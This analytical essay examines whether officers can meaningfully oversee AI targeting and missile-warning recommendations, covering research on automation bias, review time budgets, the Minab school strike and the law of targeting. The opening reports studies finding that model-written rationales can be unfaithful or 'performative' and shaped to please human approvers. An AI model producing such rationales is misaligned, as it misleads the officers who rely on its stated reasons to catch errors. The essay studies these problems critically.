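Another test alters a model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If an inserted mistake does not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Models also sometimes keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer, which researchers call "performative" reasoning.

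Some findings are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, gave substantially more faithful explanations than ordinary models, though the study used only one kind of hint. Faithfulness also seems to improve when a model cannot solve the problem without the written steps. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports a stronger link between reasoning and answer on problems that require more computation. If this holds for military software, a rationale for a complicated route plan may deserve more trust than one for calling a truck a launcher, which a model might do in one step.

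Training can make the problem worse. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* argues that developers reward models for reasons that satisfy human evaluators, so models become good at producing acceptable reasons. A model trained on the approvals of targeting staff would presumably learn to write what they approve. The final version a model shows the user can also differ from its working, which is the subject of *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). An officer in a hurry would normally read only the final version.

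An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If it mentions launch tubes in this morning's image and the officer finds them there, the officer has learned something about the truck, however the model reached its result. Faithfulness matters more when the officer is looking for grounds to override. If the recommendation is based on a mistranslated phone call that the rationale omits, the officer can confirm every stated reason and still miss the mistake.

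### Do people reject more wrong advice?

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments, published between 2015 and April 2025, with nearly 20,000 participants. They concluded that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but often fail to improve users' accuracy or reduce automation bias. Eleven of the studies were about healthcare and five about national security. Because the review included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, its findings may be more negative than those of research on explanations as a whole.

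*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many experiments, reports similar results. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but adding explanations to the advice improved performance only a little. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

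Average accuracy can also improve without people getting better at spotting an AI's errors. If the AI is right three times in four, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of greater agreement from that of better error detection. Its 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time and drew on both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, written explanations, or both.

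| What the researchers added | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts, where the two agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts, where the two disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Written explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not help them reject wrong advice. They rejected it slightly less often, but that difference could easily be chance. Showing two verdicts that agreed had a larger effect, and people then caught fewer of the AI's errors. But agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had arranged the cars so that it was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, so the second was not independent confirmation of the first.

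Missile-warning officers could have the same problem if a single model showed them separate infrared and radar verdicts. Participants in the study also ignored disagreement between verdicts. Mishra and colleagues suggest this may have been because nothing on the screen explained what a disagreement meant, and recommend that designers state what it implies for the system's reliability.

Whether the fuller display helped depends on how much harm each kind of error does. People who saw everything wrongly rejected correct advice in 17.0 per cent of all cases, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who saw only the combined advice. They wrongly accepted bad advice in 16.1 per cent of cases, compared with 14.1. If the second change is real, the fuller display does more harm than good whenever accepting bad advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, as it easily could be in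 a strike on a house. Even the best-informed group was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone would have been.

The US Army Research Laboratory took part in a similar experiment with written rationales. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations changed people's accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and further analysis suggested that this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down.

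The main evidence that explanations help comes from Australian research on a task closer to military work. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. They could accept or reject the recommendation of an automated adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. They chose more accurately when the display showed how the adviser had made its calculations, including the environmental factors it had used. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a later experiment, cites a small to medium improvement from earlier studies of this kind.

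The results probably differ because of what people could do with the information. In the Australian task, they could compare the adviser's calculation with facts such as the vehicles' fuel consumption. The car buyers learned more about how the AI had reached its verdict, but the explanations added no evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues make the same point in their discussion. The Israeli officers were less averse to AI when they saw source data, which fits either pattern because the reported outcome was willingness to strike.

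Earlier experiments in Romeo and Conti's review support the same conclusion. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but participants liked them less. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing job candidates checked the AI more thoroughly after learning that it might be wrong, and that thorough checking improved their decisions. Reminding them of their responsibility had no significant effect. The Australian trainees who heard a similar warning seem to have ignored their labels instead, perhaps because they had only a 20-second clip and no file to consult.

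People also need feedback on how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people can learn when to rely on an AI by using explanations and confidence scores as cues. But feedback is not always enough. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not help. Targeting officers often don't get such feedback, since nobody may ever establish whether a destroyed house was a headquarters.

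### Must an officer understand the recommendation?

Some people hold that nobody should act on a lethal recommendation they cannot understand. *The Forge*, an Australian Defence publication, bases a version of this argument on the commander's duty to justify decisions to subordinates, peers and the public, which is hard to do if the commander cannot account for an AI's conclusion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when they should. But it says only that explainability and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites" for good oversight.

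Wood takes the opposite view for the people who use military AI, though not for the engineers who build and repair it. Soldiers need to predict when a system will fail, and they can learn to do so without knowing why it fails. Wood compares opaque weapons with combat dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general far better but be worse at predicting what that particular dog will do. People are opaque too, since they often know something without being able to say how they know it.

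People can rely on tools without knowing how they work. A pilot can rely on an altimeter without being able to build one. The philosopher Alex John London noted in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. He argued that in medicine, careful testing of an AI system's accuracy should matter more than an explanation of its output.

Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. A short one may omit the factor that matters, and nobody has time to read a long one in combat. Armed forces might treat the presence of an explanation as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable, and then give the system to people who are barely familiar with it. The experiments on reliance support this worry. So does *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, in which transparency increased both people's trust in an AI's competence and the responsibility they attributed to it. An explanation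 meant to keep commanders accountable could therefore make them feel less responsible.

Suppose software has marked a truck under camouflage netting as a rocket launcher, and a commander must approve or reject the strike. A rule that the commander must understand the recommendation could require knowing how the software works, why it marked this truck, or what evidence shows that the truck is a launcher. Knowing how a neural network works would not help. Knowing why it marked the truck would help if the explanation matched how the software actually reached its result, but the commander usually cannot tell whether it does. A new drone picture showing launch tubes would help much more, even if the commander knew nothing about the software. Read strictly, the rule would forbid a strike supported by good evidence from outside the software and could allow one supported only by a convincing explanation.

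The argument from reliability fails for a different reason. A commander told that the software is right 95 per cent of the time knows how it performs on trucks in general, perhaps only in the desert where it was tested, but not whether it is right about this truck. The comparisons with search dogs, drugs and altimeters also leave out checks that targeting may lack. When a search dog reacts to a bag, someone opens the bag. A doctor watches how a patient responds to a drug and can stop it, and technicians test altimeters against a known pressure. Nobody can undo a strike, and the enemy is trying to disguise the launchers.

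Wood assumes that developers test systems thoroughly and that each system has a handler who knows it intimately. In September 2026, many Maven users had worked with the software for less than nine months, so the second assumption is doubtful for Maven. The analogy also fits some systems better than others. Wood mostly discusses weapons that a soldier releases after deciding whether to trust them in a certain place. With a decision-support system, a person decides on each target. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and the same is true of defences.

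Human reasoning is opaque too, and an intelligence analyst's stated reasons may be a story made up afterwards. But a commander rarely has to rely on the analyst's self-knowledge, because the analyst can point to the photograph, say who took it and admit what is missing. Software that did this reliably would deserve the same treatment, though a commander would be wrong to trust either the analyst or the software on a fluent account alone.

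### What the officer could use instead

A more defensible requirement is to give the officer evidence they can check independently, test results for the present conditions, and an alert when conditions fall outside those tested. The officer can use each of these to doubt a particular output without understanding the model.

The drone picture of the truck is independent evidence. A person's own judgment can be too, if they form it before seeing the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining separate human and AI judgments was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. An analyst could first classify the truck from the raw image, and the unit could then recheck cases where the analyst and the software disagree. This takes more work than approving the software's recommendations, and it helps only where the analyst can judge the image.

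A test record for the present conditions would show how the software performed on similar cases. "Right about 41 of 50 netted trucks in woodland, in winter" is more useful to a commander than "94 per cent confidence", partly because it shows how small the test was. Armed forces would have to collect such figures and keep them current, which they can do only by finding out afterwards what was under the netting.

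The signal would warn the officer that the record no longer applies, for instance because the picture comes from a new sensor or shows a vehicle absent from the tests. Gaube and colleagues suggest software that alerts overseers when important measures go out of bounds, and they describe people taking over when an AI reaches the limits of its competence. Ordinary confidence scores are unreliable for this, since a model may assign high confidence to an object unlike any in its training data. But a detector of unfamiliar conditions will also produce false alarms and misses, and it may miss a good decoy because the decoy looks familiar. Officers must also be told what the warning means for the recommendation, or they may ignore it as the car buyers ignored the conflicting verdicts.

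The three kinds of support are not equally available for every decision. No country has a test record for warnings of a massive nuclear attack, so a missile-warning officer has to rely mainly on independent sensors. A crew defending against a missile seconds away may have no time to check a second source and must rely on a test record and a signal that the situation is unusual. When software names a man as a militant, there may be no picture to confirm it and no reliable record of past cases. The written rationale may then be the only support on the screen, and the reviewer can do little except trace its claims to the original reports.

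## How much time is there to doubt a recommendation?

An officer needs time to trace a rationale back to the original reports. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why there may be too little. In nuclear early warning, time is inherently scarce because a missile is already in flight. In targeting, superiors can create the shortage by pressing people to keep pace with the software. Both causes are often present in real cases, and even the nuclear deadline depends partly on policy.

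### The time budget of a missile warning

A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to reach another continent. A missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less. In October 1979, during a false alarm about a submarine launch, only four or five minutes remained while the officers were still on the telephone.

According to Falcone and colleagues, American planners concluded that a counterstrike needed a launch sequence of at least five minutes. They counted 30 minutes from a reliable warning to impact, which left at most 25 to detect the attack, assess the warning, reach the president and decide. The real time would have been shorter, because a missile would have been flying for some time before anyone had a reliable warning.

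The table shows a possible timeline for a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight. The times for satellite detection, comparing the sensors and briefing the president are assumptions.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the launch and software raises an alert |
| 3 | An operator reports the warning |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars can first detect the missile |
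| 12 to 17 | Officers finish comparing the radar and satellite data |
| 15 to 20 | Staff have reached and briefed the president |
| 25 | Last moment for a launch order |
| 30 | Impact |

By these figures, the president has 5 to 10 minutes, or less if the flight is shorter or staff take longer to make contact. The operator's two minutes come from a fictional sergeant. Falcone and colleagues drew on open sources to create him, so the figure may be realistic, but it is not an official limit. The radar times come from Global Zero.

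Between the third minute and the tenth, an officer who doubts the satellite warning has time to check it but almost no new evidence. The radar data that could settle the question arrives when time is running out.

In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to reject a false warning of attack, which would fit within the time available. On 3 June 1980, the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real missile would have landed. The officers had decided long before then that the data were false, but a president who waited for the formal result would have missed the deadline.

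If a submarine's missile landed after 15 minutes, the same launch sequence would leave 10 minutes for everything else, although the coastal radars would also detect the missile sooner. An enemy could reduce the available time further by tampering with warning data. Falcone and colleagues think that a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide real missiles this way than to invent false ones, because every minute of delay would help its strike.

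### Launch under attack

The deadline at 25 minutes exists because the United States wants to be able to launch before the enemy's warheads land. It adopted this posture in 1979 because planners feared that a surprise attack by thousands of Soviet land-based missiles could destroy American silos and command posts and leave the country unable to respond. A missile in a silo cannot move, and nobody can recall it after launch. Bombers can take off and return, and submarines at sea are hard to find, so neither creates the same urgency. Planners nevertheless extended the posture to submarine missiles in the 1980s.

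The argument for keeping the option to launch missiles before enemy warheads arrive is that it deters attack. An enemy gains less from attacking silos it expects to be empty, and the president remains free not to launch. Falcone and colleagues reply that merely having the option puts pressure on the president, because holding back is still a choice the president will have to answer for if the attack is real.

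They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads for each remaining military target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would by then be empty and not worth hitting. This weakens the fear of losing the silo-based missiles, but does not address the other fear, that an attack would kill the president or cut communications before anyone gave an order.

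The delayed order that Falcone and colleagues favour is meant for that case. It would also let their sergeant at the screen report a warning at once and keep checking it, because the report would no longer push the president towards something irreversible. Although physics fixes the flight time, a government could change the policy that requires a decision before impact.

### Does faster software buy time?

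Supporters of AI in missile warning argue that it will make fewer errors and give decision-makers more time. Amoroso and colleagues trace this argument to sources including the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The need is probably growing. Falcone and colleagues point out that more countries now have nuclear weapons, so staff must compare more radar data and intelligence in the same few minutes, and machine learning could take over some of that work.

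Amoroso and colleagues doubt that automated warnings give people more time to decide, because checking the warnings also takes time. Even a system with an excellent test record can raise a rare false alarm, and with nuclear weapons one may be enough to cause a disaster, so someone has to examine every alert. This takes longer when people can't see why the system raised it.

Their reply is right about some of the minutes. If software cuts the first three minutes of the budget to one, an officer who waits for the radars gains nothing, because the missile must still fly for 10 to 15 minutes before the radars can see it. If the officer instead spends four minutes finding out why the model raised the alert, and nothing else can happen meanwhile, the president loses two minutes overall.

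But crews can do much of the work at the same time. One can compare the alert with raw sensor data while another calls the president and a third calculates where the missiles would land. Checking then takes more staff rather than more time, so an earlier alert does leave the president longer to decide. The claim that AI provides more time is therefore most plausible where separate crews check alerts in parallel and have access to the raw data. If nobody checks, the software still saves time, but the president uses it to consider a warning that no person has examined.

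### The reports from Gaza

The best-known account of induced haste is +972 and Local Call's reporting on Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues rely on two of the articles, from 2023 and 2024, which concern different systems.

The earlier article is about Gospel. Automation had raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about a 730-fold increase if it kept up that rate. One source compared the work to a factory and complained of having "no time to delve deep into the target".

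The later article, about Lavender, reported the 20-second checks on whether a target was male. Such a check would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss almost every man among the roughly 10 per cent of people whom Lavender reportedly marked wrongly.

Gospel's output of 100 targets a day is not enough to explain 20-second reviews. Spending 20 minutes on each target would take about 33 hours a day, which five people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Lavender's list of names may have been much longer, or commanders may have thought a longer check was not worth the effort.

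The Israeli military denies that AI makes the targeting decisions and says trained people do. This does not contradict the claim about timing, because a trained person can make a decision in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, however, dispute the timing.

One officer's account cannot establish how long reviews took across a whole division, and other officers may have checked the same names earlier or later. Time stamps from the review software would settle much of the dispute. Without them, the 20-second figure is credible for one officer but doubtful as an average.

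### What haste does to judgment

Amoroso and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slower analysis to explain the danger of haste. Under a tight deadline, people tend to accept their intuitions before analysis can correct them. When they rely on intuition, they also judge from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. Someone looking at a list of proposed targets may therefore overlook a reason to reject one because it is in a file that nobody has opened. The software's suggestion can also be an anchor, keeping people's later judgments closer to it than they would otherwise be.

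The theory is plausible, and researchers have found automation bias in experiments on aviation and other time-critical work. But Amoroso and colleagues' evidence for it in targeting consists of testimony and anecdotes, including reports of friendly fire.

Recent experiments with military participants provide limited evidence about the effect of time, even though their deadlines were short. The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and still rarely followed wrong advice, so haste does not always produce deference. However, the study tested only those two limits, so it cannot show what the cadets would have done with ten minutes. The Australian trainees watched clips about as long as the reported Lavender check and made many mistakes, but the software's labels did not clearly influence their answers, so people in a hurry can evidently make mistakes without deferring to the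 machine.

Studies of civilian tasks also suggest that extra time alone does not help. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them more accurate, but people who checked thoroughly chose better job candidates. Perhaps they spent the time on evidence, while the others spent it on the AI's argument.

A better test would give all reviewers the same recommendations and files, and randomly assign each reviewer 20 seconds, two minutes or 20 minutes per case. It would have to count both the wrong recommendations they accepted and the right ones they rejected.

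### The pace of the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry calculate in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that this was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

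US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had been preparing for this pace for some time. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led the command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said it had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book's claim that Maven has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. That figure probably describes what the system could process, since 5,000 strikes in one day would be more than a third of the whole campaign's 13,000.

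Accounts differ on what AI contributed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Claude does not directly create targets, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions." These accounts are compatible if "generate" means drawing up a ranked list from sites that analysts had already identified.

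The shortage of time on the first day was largely self-imposed. Much of the list would have been fixed sites that the military had identified long before. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that Central Command maintains. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

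Planners wanted to strike so much at once to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. But this required only that the missiles arrive together, so staff could have checked fixed sites one at a time, well in advance. With a mobile launcher, the enemy sets part of the deadline, because the launcher may drive away within minutes.

### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was a building in the southern town of Minab that had become the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

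The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the school from the base to 2013–2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. A 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents the school's website and years of other online activity.

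An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A US official said in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that the people who developed the targets therefore did not know the building was a school. Maven received the site still classified as a Guard facility, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

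Reports of AI's role have changed. In March, Albergotti's unnamed sources blamed human analysts and their outdated list, and Albergotti thought that AI would probably not have made such a mistake. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part. By September, officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target.

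Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, the company has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that Maven did not do so reliably in February.

The later account does not refute the earlier one. People created the error and failed to correct it, and no public evidence shows that AI invented it. But some staff apparently trusted the software to find such errors, which gave them less reason to look for themselves. This is an error of omission, in which they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Albergotti describes a similar gap in the final review, when people look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can send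 the site for a computer comparison of old and new images. But a reviewer who has only the outdated information has no reason to request the comparison that would reveal the change.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior commander's presence at the site without adequately verifying it, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the White House and State Department rejected its report. The commander's alleged presence would be a different reason for the strike from an outdated database entry, although planners could have relied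 on both.

The Pentagon's own findings are known only through officials who spoke anonymously. In October, the department planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 175, mainly because they were made at different stages of the difficult work of identifying the dead. By the end of the first day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that there were at least 108 bodies, and within days state media had reported about 150 deaths and then 168. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first. Early counts may therefore have included some victims twice.

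In April, after DNA tests, the local prosecutor lowered the total from 168 to 156. Later that month Iranian state television gave a breakdown that adds up to 155, according to Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026). The two counts seem to differ only because the prosecutor included a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. The lower figure is the best supported. The number 168 remains common partly because Iran's government made it a symbol, and the national football team wore it on golden pins at the World Cup.

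### How many reviewers a target list needs

A commander can work out in advance how much checking a unit has time for:

reviewers needed = recommendations per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes per shift

For 1,000 recommendations a day and eight-hour shifts without breaks, the formula gives these results.

| Time for each review | Reviewer-hours a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
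| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |

One person can therefore approve the whole list at 20 seconds per target, while a proper check takes 42 people. Before automation, producing 1,000 targets would have taken far more work than reviewing them. Once software produces the list in minutes, review becomes one of the largest remaining parts of the work, and a commander who wants to go faster will be tempted to cut back on it.

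Forty-two people are still few compared with the 2,000 who did targeting work in the Iraq war of 2003. If the 20 people who replaced those 2,000 in 2022 had only reviewed recommendations, at a rate of 1,000 a day, each recommendation would have received about ten minutes.

The table assumes that every review ends on time. Suppose that one recommendation in ten looks doubtful and needs another two hours, perhaps for a new image or a call to the unit that supplied the report. That adds 200 hours of work a day, which would take 25 more reviewers. A unit with exactly 42 reviewers would fall behind whenever they checked doubtful recommendations properly, and they would soon learn to treat fewer targets as doubtful.

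Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to the officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, and no member of any such team reviewed the Minab site. One person working through 1,000 targets in a single shift would have had about 29 seconds for each, compared with almost five minutes for the original ten. At 20 minutes per target, one person would have needed about 42 working days to review the whole list. The ten could have finished in a little over four, which would have been feasible before a war whose starting date Washington helped to choose.

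More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check a different source. The database entry for Minab listed a Revolutionary Guard facility, so rereading it for 20 minutes, or having 42 people read it, would not have revealed the school. A few minutes looking at a recent satellite image or the school's website might have been enough to stop the strike.

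## What does the law require of someone who cannot check the output?

People who plan a strike have a legal duty to make such checks when they can. The duty comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has 174 member states. Several of its rules apply to a reviewer who receives a recommendation without reasons, although its drafters did not have targeting software in mind.

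| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Anyone deciding whether to attack that person |
| Article 57(2)(a) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful, or that civilian harm would be excessive | Names nobody, so it also covers people carrying out the attack |

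Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

The presumption of civilian status protects people only when someone doubts that a target is military. A high confidence score may not raise that doubt, and at Minab nothing in the database entry indicated to planners that the building was a school. For opaque outputs, the duty to verify matters more than the presumption because it also covers targets that nobody has questioned.

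Anna Greipl points out in *Deciding with AI Systems* that the phrase "those who plan or decide" implies that a human being is responsible. States have disagreed about how far down the ranks the duty reaches. For many years Switzerland accepted it only for officers commanding a battalion or a larger unit. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the duty to cancel binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. That is sensible, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But on this reading, if an army gives its reviewers no way to stop a strike, they have no duty to stop it, and only their commanders do.

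### The American and Israeli versions

The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but they accept many of its targeting rules as customary international law, which binds states because states generally follow it and regard it as law.

In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual, which since 2015 had denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed, partly out of concern that enemy fighters would exploit one. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military targets. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described this as a "legal duty to presume" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

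*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger civilians and warfighters. In the Articles of War series on the revised manual, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts call the presumption a misnomer and point to a footnote that qualifies it.

Under the revised rule, commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point who had pressed for the presumption, defends this in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), arguing that the treaty's drafters never meant every doubt to rule out an attack.

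According to *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, 2023), by the American military lawyer John Merriam, Israel applies the treaty's two presumptions as customary law and judges its commanders by what was reasonable on the information available. Merriam relied on research in Israel from years before the Gaza war and had no inside information about current strikes, so his account is good evidence of Israel's legal position but not of its recent practice.

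Israel's stated policy on automated outputs is stricter than the treaty. In 2024, the Israeli military (IDF) said that its data tools cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target. Checking only that a target was male would break this rule, unless an analyst had verified the target at another stage.

### How much doubt is too much?

The test in courts and military manuals is what a reasonable commander would have believed. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test to Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant.

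An honest belief is therefore not enough if it was careless. But the test also excludes hindsight, so a strike that kills a civilian may be lawful if the attacker had good grounds and made the feasible checks. An attacker who skipped an easy check may breach the duty to verify even if the person killed was a fighter.

Armed forces have tried to state how certain an attacker must be. American troops in Iraq carried a card that called for "reasonable certainty", while some American counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty". *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects any fixed threshold. In their view, the attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians.

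This resembles the earlier formula for acting on a warning, in which the required probability is C / (B + C). C is the harm of striking a civilian by mistake and B is the loss from letting a real target go. Without a limit on the formula, if B were nine times C, a 10 per cent chance that a man was a fighter would be enough to justify killing him. The presumption of civilian status should prevent this. In 2016, Schmitt and two other lawyers proposed that it should apply at least where the evidence points towards civilian status or the officer is not "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. With that minimum, a target's value can lower the certainty a commander needs, but cannot justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

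The commander must also have made all feasible checks. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. For example, a commander need not send a patrol through a minefield to inspect a truck.

It is less clear whether a commander can justify skipping precautions by a shortage of time that the army itself created. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party which chooses a faster, AI-based method cannot use the lost time as an excuse. Schmitt notes, however, that an alternative which sacrifices military advantage is not legally feasible, and speed may itself be an advantage. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument when the targets are fixed sites, which staff can check long before a campaign opens. Its argument is weaker when a fast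 series of strikes keeps the enemy from regrouping. International courts do not seem to have settled the question.

### A man marked as a fighter

Suppose software marks a man as a fighter with 95 per cent confidence but shows no source. He is at home in ordinary clothes, and a reviewer must approve or reject a strike.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For this man, legal qualification means the reviewer has to ask whom the software's label "fighter" covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that membership of an armed group makes someone a target only if they have a continuous combat role. Israel and the United States reject that limit, but even on their view, members of a group's political wing are targets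 only while they take part in hostilities, so a label that included them would be too broad.

Classification means asking what connects a man to the group, and identification means asking whether the man in the house is the man in the record, since a phone can pass to someone else. A score of 95 per cent may apply to only one of these questions, and the reviewer does not know which.

The law does not exclude any kind of evidence, so the score counts as information. If the reviewer knew that it had been right in 95 of 100 similar cases, it would be worth about as much as a report from an informant with the same record. Here the reviewer does not know how often the score has been right, and it may be far too high if few men in the area are fighters.

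Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that users who cannot see when a system's inferences are unreliable cannot meet their legal obligations. This is right about a reviewer who has only the score, but too strong for one who can confirm the target from outside the software. *JUSTICE* (2026), an Israeli legal journal, suggests the more modest requirement that commanders know which data feed the system, how it weighs them and where it is vulnerable. That knowledge would help the reviewer judge the score but would not replace evidence about the man.

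The reviewer may reject the target without proving the software wrong, hold it back, or pass it on with the doubt stated. They must make whatever checks are feasible, starting with a request for the source. If a commander will make the decision, the reviewer must say that the software's score is the only evidence, because the commander may otherwise assume that an analyst has confirmed it. Unless the evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe that the man is a fighter, the reviewer must treat him as a civilian. They must not approve the strike on the basis of a high score or a lack of evidence that he is harmless, since he does not have to prove that he is a civilian.

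If a second source, such as an agent who knows the neighbourhood, can report in an hour, what the law requires depends on how much harm the delay would do.

| Situation | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| The man is asleep and a drone is watching the house | Wait for the agent, because waiting costs almost nothing |
| He is about to leave, and the software ranks him as a minor member | Let him go unless a quicker check is possible |
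| The drone shows him aiming a rocket launcher at a town | Stop waiting, because his own conduct makes him a target |
| Only the software indicates that he will launch a rocket in ten minutes | Look for a quick check, and do not treat the claimed urgency as proof |

The last case is the hardest because the American manual lists the time available, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage among the relevant circumstances, and all three favour acting quickly. But the reviewer knows about the rocket only from the software that marked the man. If the software has confused him with someone else, the emergency is probably false as well. Warning the town or sending the drone to look would take minutes and put nobody in the house at risk.

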